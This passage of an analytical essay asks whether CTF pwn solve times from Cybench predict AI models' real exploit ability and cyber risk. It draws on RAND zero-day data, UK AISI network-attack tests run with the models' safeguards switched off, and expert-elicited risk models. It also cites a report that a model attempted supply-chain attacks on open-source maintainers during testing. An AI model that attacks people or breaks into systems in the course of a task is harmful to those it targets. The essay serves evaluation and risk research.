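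It is better to keep human time as the axis and use model results to check it. Nguyen and Fithian propose plotting each task's inferred difficulty against its human time, so that readers can see where the relationship is steep, flat or absent. For pwn, such a plot needs far more tasks than the two in Cybench, but not every task needs a human time. Evaluators could run many models on a large set of pwn challenges, infer each challenge's difficulty from the results, and pay experts to attempt a sample spread from the easiest to the hardest. The timed sample would have to consist of pwn challenges. *BRIDGE* used human times from software engineering, and an hour of writing software may not be as hard for a model as an hour of exploiting a compiled program.

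## Puzzle time and the effort of developing a real exploit

First solve times come from puzzles, but evaluators mostly want to know how well a model could attack real software. A pwn challenge takes the fastest team minutes or hours, while developing a real exploit often takes professionals weeks. The two measurements begin and end at different stages of the work, so their ratio can't be used to convert one into the other.

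### What a puzzle leaves out

A pwn player has several advantages over someone developing a real exploit. The organisers have chosen a target, usually a small program, planted a flaw in it, and checked that the flaw leads to the flag. A player who is stuck after five hours therefore knows that a solution exists. Someone studying real software may be reading code with no usable flaw and has to decide when to give up.

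Dead ends can take up most of the time spent developing a real exploit. Suppose a researcher needs eight hours to examine one component of a large program, and one component in five has a flaw worth exploiting. On average, the researcher will have to examine five components to find one with such a flaw, which takes 40 hours. A challenge author who gives players only the flawed component removes 32 of those hours.

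Players also get a fixed environment, often with a copy of the exact program that runs on the server. A researcher may have to buy the product, set up test machines, and find out which versions people use.

A player needs an exploit to work only once. If it works in one of 20 tries on average and the server restarts after each failure, a player who runs it 20 times has a 64% chance of getting the flag, while an attacker who gets a single try before a crash alerts the defenders has a 5% chance of success. Making the exploit reliable can take much longer than making it work once, and first-solve time doesn't include that extra work.

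### Weeks for a real exploit

Ablon and Bogart's 2017 RAND study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, analysed zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the people who could fix them. According to Federal Times (2017), the data covered more than 200 vulnerabilities from 2002 to 2016, 40% of which were still unknown to the public. Once someone had found a vulnerability, developing a fully functioning exploit took a median of 22 days.

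The 22 days therefore exclude the search for the flaw, which is a large part of many pwn challenges. They also exclude some of the later work. The study's list of other costs, quoted by Threatpost, includes test infrastructure and adapting an exploit to several versions of a product. Those costs can continue for years, since the vulnerabilities had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years.

In calendar time, RAND's median of 22 days is 21 times as long as Cybench's longest first solve time and more than 400 times as long as the 75 minutes for the pwn task Delulu. Part of the gap with Delulu comes from comparing a median with the fastest team's time, rather than from differences between puzzles and real software. If the median team needed 13 times as long as the fastest, as in the log-normal example with 1,000 teams, RAND's figure would still be about 30 times the median team's time.

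Development time also varied greatly. Threatpost reports that developers finished 71% of the exploits within 30 days, but the slowest took 2.5 years. If development times followed a log-normal curve with a median of 22 days and 71% of projects finished by day 30, the longest of 200 projects would take about 100 days. The slowest exploit took about nine times that long, so a few exploits were far harder than one would expect from the typical times. Abandoned projects, which have no completion time, may have been harder still.

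These figures describe human work on software from 2002 to 2016. Defences against memory errors and the tools for getting around them have both improved since then, so the median could now be longer or shorter.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, measured the delay between a patch and the publication of an exploit, not the time spent developing the exploit. It matched 11,079 public exploits to catalogued vulnerabilities and found an average delay of 37 days. That is similar to RAND's median, but a developer could finish an exploit in a day and publish it a month later. In 14% of cases, the exploit came out before the patch, so the delay can't represent working time.

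### Hours for a known flaw

The benchmarks CVE-Bench and CyberGym use known flaws in real software. Estimates calibrated by the professionals in the Lyptus study range from 2.4 to 4.6 hours for CVE-Bench tasks and from 2.8 to 6.5 hours for CyberGym tasks. If RAND's developers worked eight hours a day on weekdays, 22 days would include about 125 working hours, 19 times the longest CyberGym estimate.

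Most of the difference probably comes from what the tasks require. In CyberGym's standard task, the agent receives a description of the flaw and the vulnerable program's source code. It has to produce an input that triggers the flaw, usually by crashing the program, but it doesn't have to take control of the program. The task therefore ends at about the point where RAND starts timing.

CVE-Bench requires a working attack, but its targets are web applications, so we can infer little from its times about exploiting compiled programs. The evaluators also choose a vulnerable application and install it in a test environment beforehand.

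The table compares the work that each time covers.

| Work | First solve time, pwn challenge | Expert estimate, CyberGym | RAND's development time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | No | No | No |
| Finding a flaw | Yes, in a program known to have one | Partly, with a description | No |
| Triggering the flaw | Yes | Yes | May already be done |
| Turning it into a working attack | Yes, in one environment | No | Yes |
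| Adapting it to other versions | No | No | A separate cost |
| Avoiding active defenders | Rarely | No | Not part of the measure |

No row has a full "yes" in all three columns. Even for the same flaw, the three measured times could be a few hours, a few hours and several weeks without being inconsistent.

### Whether skill at puzzles carries over

A model that solves day-long puzzles may still fail at real work that takes weeks. Long projects require a series of dependent steps, and each step adds to the chance of failure. A model with an 80% chance of completing each of ten such steps would complete all ten only about 11% of the time.

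Results from UK AISI's simulated networks support this objection. One test, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a small company network. UK AISI reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on Cybench but completed an average of only 16 steps. Claude Mythos Preview, also perfect on Cybench, averaged 22 steps and finished the attack in three of ten attempts. Even this test was easier than a real attack, because UK AISI had built in a route for the model to find. UK AISI also notes that its networks had no active defenders at the time and no penalties for setting off alerts.

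But much of the time people spend on real work goes into searches that can run in parallel. A model with a 5% chance of finding a flaw in one attempt would have a 92% chance of finding it at least once in 50 independent attempts. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes, but an agent doesn't need to work for weeks without a break if many short attempts can do the same search.

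Agents can also finish long tasks quickly. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds on a reverse engineering task that UK AISI thought might take an expert about 12 hours. That is about 70 times as fast, so how long a task takes people doesn't show how long a model will need.

By late 2026, models were finding and exploiting flaws in real software. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra discovered exploitable zero-day vulnerabilities in browsers and operating systems without human help. The model also scored perfectly on ExploitBench, a public benchmark. AI has found flaws in internet-connected devices too (Geller, 2026, *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*).

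Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware.

| Difficulty label | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did far better than the older model but solved none of the Elite challenges, the hardest real targets in the set. Below that level, the difficulty labels are a weak guide to success. GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose slightly with each step from Easy to Hard. These reversals could be due to the small number of challenges, but a difficulty scale for real systems needs as much checking as one for puzzles.

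### The network without a planted route

The strongest reply to the objection is the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026). Zero Energy is the institute's hardest simulated company network. According to the abstract of the institute's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it tests whether a model can find and exploit a route through a network whose builders did not plan one. Experts had reviewed the design for security weaknesses. Because the builders planted no route, the models faced some of the uncertainty that a pwn challenge removes.

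The run counts, times and costs come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models tested their own theories about how to get in, and wrote or fixed tools. The institute says no model had done this in its earlier networks. Another run lasted 42.6 hours, which shows that an agent can pursue one goal for almost two days.

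Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the conditions that made the test easier than a real attack. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automated security controls, but nobody was watching it or responding. A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended, although the models had no login details. The institute describes this as equivalent to an attacker who already has a foothold, and plans separate tests starting inside and outside the network.

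Other conditions could have made the attack harder. The models had no internet access. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways to break in, though also less to navigate.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which shows that it can break into this network reliably. The result shows less about other networks, just as o1's ten successes on Delulu showed little about other pwn challenges. As with Hack The Box machines, success may not involve binary exploitation, so the result can't be treated as a pwn score.

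Zero Energy also has no human solve time. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it, and some coverage compared those five months with the model's five hours. Thesis9 points out that this compares building a test with passing it. Without timed human attempts, evaluators can't place Zero Energy on the same scale as Cybench tasks, and the institute can't quantify how much harder it is than The Last Ones.

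Evaluators can instead base a threshold on what a model achieves. OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability as "Critical" if, without human help, the model can either develop working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems or, given a general goal, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets. Thesis9 reports that the institute considers its results to support that rating. Neither condition is stated in hours, so evaluators can judge whether a model meets it without converting from puzzle time.

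Puzzle time is a poor predictor of what models can do outside puzzles, and relying on it can make evaluators expect success too early or too late. Opus 4.6's perfect score on Cybench would have been a bad reason to expect it to finish The Last Ones. But an evaluator who used RAND's figure of 22 days, and assumed a model must handle tasks that long before it can produce a real exploit, would have expected success much too late. The longest task in UK AISI's timed suite takes an expert 12 hours, and models were already exploiting flaws in real software before anyone had measured a time horizon of several weeks.

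### From a solved task to a risk estimate

Risk models need the conversion anyway, because they are meant to predict harm from test results. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a direct formula for calculating risk from a model's abilities as desirable. Without one, it relies on experts' estimates of how much each level of ability would help an attacker.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, held a two-hour workshop in which experts considered a criminal group attacking a large company. The experts estimated the chance that the group would succeed in one step, creating and deploying malware, if it had a model that could solve a given Cybench task but nothing harder. They were told to assume a 25% chance without AI.

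Five experts gave revised estimates for all of the first four tasks. Their average estimates were:

| Hardest task the model can solve | First solve time | Average estimated chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 min | 27% |
| Network Tools | 42 min | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 2 h 3 min | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 h 4 min | 48% |

For a model that solves all of Cybench, the overall estimate was 40% to 65%.

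Unbreakable's first solve time is three times that of Network Tools, but the experts' average estimate did not rise. One expert lowered an estimate from 45% to 40% because Unbreakable seemed tedious and less useful for making malware. Another worried that its first solve time was misleading. The experts considered what each task involved as well as how long it took people.

Expert comments on Network Tools, a pwn task, show how hard it is to convert puzzle time into the effort of developing a real exploit. One expert thought a model that could solve the task might help attackers find unknown flaws but not avoid detection, and a second expert also doubted that it would help them much in evading defenders. The first expert called the program a "toy" and expected the model to do worse on more complex programs.

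The experts' estimates depended more on what they thought puzzles mean than on how difficult the puzzles were. The experts worked in two groups. One thought that solving hard CTF tasks would greatly help criminals with limited skills, while the other thought that real malware development was too messy for isolated puzzles to predict. For Just Another Pickle Jail, the three experts from the first group averaged 58% and the two from the second averaged 33%. That 25-percentage-point gap is twice the rise in the overall average from Network Tools to Just Another Pickle Jail.

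The effect of a wrong first solve time depends on where the task lies on the scale. In the continuous curve that Murray and colleagues drew through the estimates, the averages are flat between 42 minutes and about two hours, so an error of a factor of two would hardly change the result there. Between two and four hours, the same error would shift the estimate by about 13 percentage points. The shape of the curve is very uncertain because there were so few experts.

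### How errors spread through a full risk model

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the method to nine complete attack scenarios. In each one, the expected yearly harm is

harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is also a product, of the chances of success at each step, because an attack fails if any necessary step fails. For each step, an expert estimates the chance of success given that the previous step worked and that the attacker has a model of a certain ability. Nine human experts made these estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Language models acting as experts made them for the other eight scenarios.

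Murray and colleagues represent a model's ability by the hardest benchmark task it can solve. They rank Cybench tasks by first solve time, although they note that some tasks take a long time without being difficult. Only the order of the tasks matters at this stage, so multiplying all the solve times by the same number would not affect the ranking.

Company reports often give only a total score, so Murray and colleagues also had to guess which tasks a model had solved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved about 20 of the 42 tasks in the current version of Cybench. They assumed these were the 20 with the shortest first solve times, the longest of which was 45 minutes. Human experts had assessed only five Cybench tasks, and the nearest one below 45 minutes had a first solve time of 11 minutes. In their risk model, the researchers therefore treated Sonnet 4.5 as able to solve that task and nothing harder.

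With steps this coarse, one wrong time can make a large difference. MOTP is 22nd in the ranking because Cybench lists its first solve time as 52 minutes, but the true time could be as long as 292 minutes. Suppose a model has solved 23 tasks. In the current ranking, the 23rd task is FailProof, and the nearest easier task that the human experts assessed is again the one at 11 minutes. If MOTP moves to 292 minutes, the 23rd task becomes Partial Tenacity, which the experts did assess, with a first solve time between 52 and 75 minutes. The same test results would then imply that the attacker has a much more capable assistant.

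The ransomware scenario multiplies the estimated chances of success for six steps, so small errors can compound into a large one. If a misplaced task led experts to put each chance 10% too high, for example at 55% instead of 50%, the estimated chance of completing the attack would be 77% too high. If the error affected only three of the steps, the estimate would be 33% too high.

The damage is limited because not every estimate depends on Cybench. Murray and colleagues used it mainly for steps that involve cryptography or creative use of tools. For exploitation, they used BountyBench, a benchmark of real vulnerabilities from bug bounty programs. BountyBench has no solve times, so they combined four difficulty rankings made by language models and had an expert check a sample. Neither of Cybench's two pwn tasks is among the ten they selected to represent levels of ability, so a pwn task's first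 solve time affects the result only by shifting the positions of other tasks.

Differences between estimators can be larger than any of these errors. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times those of the language models. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

Saturation creates an error that better solve times can't fix. Once a model solves every Cybench task, its rating in the risk model is at its maximum. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview would get the same Cybench rating and contribute the same amount to every estimate that depends on it, although Mythos Preview got much further in The Last Ones.

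In their March 2025 paper, Murray and colleagues argue that building more CTFs won't close the gap between test results and risk. They recommend measuring the steps of an attack more directly, for example by comparing how people perform with and without AI, as RAND later did for the UK institute. Such trials are expensive and can only test models that already exist. Nobody can run a realistic trial with the most capable state hackers, so Murray and colleagues still rely on expert judgement for those attackers.
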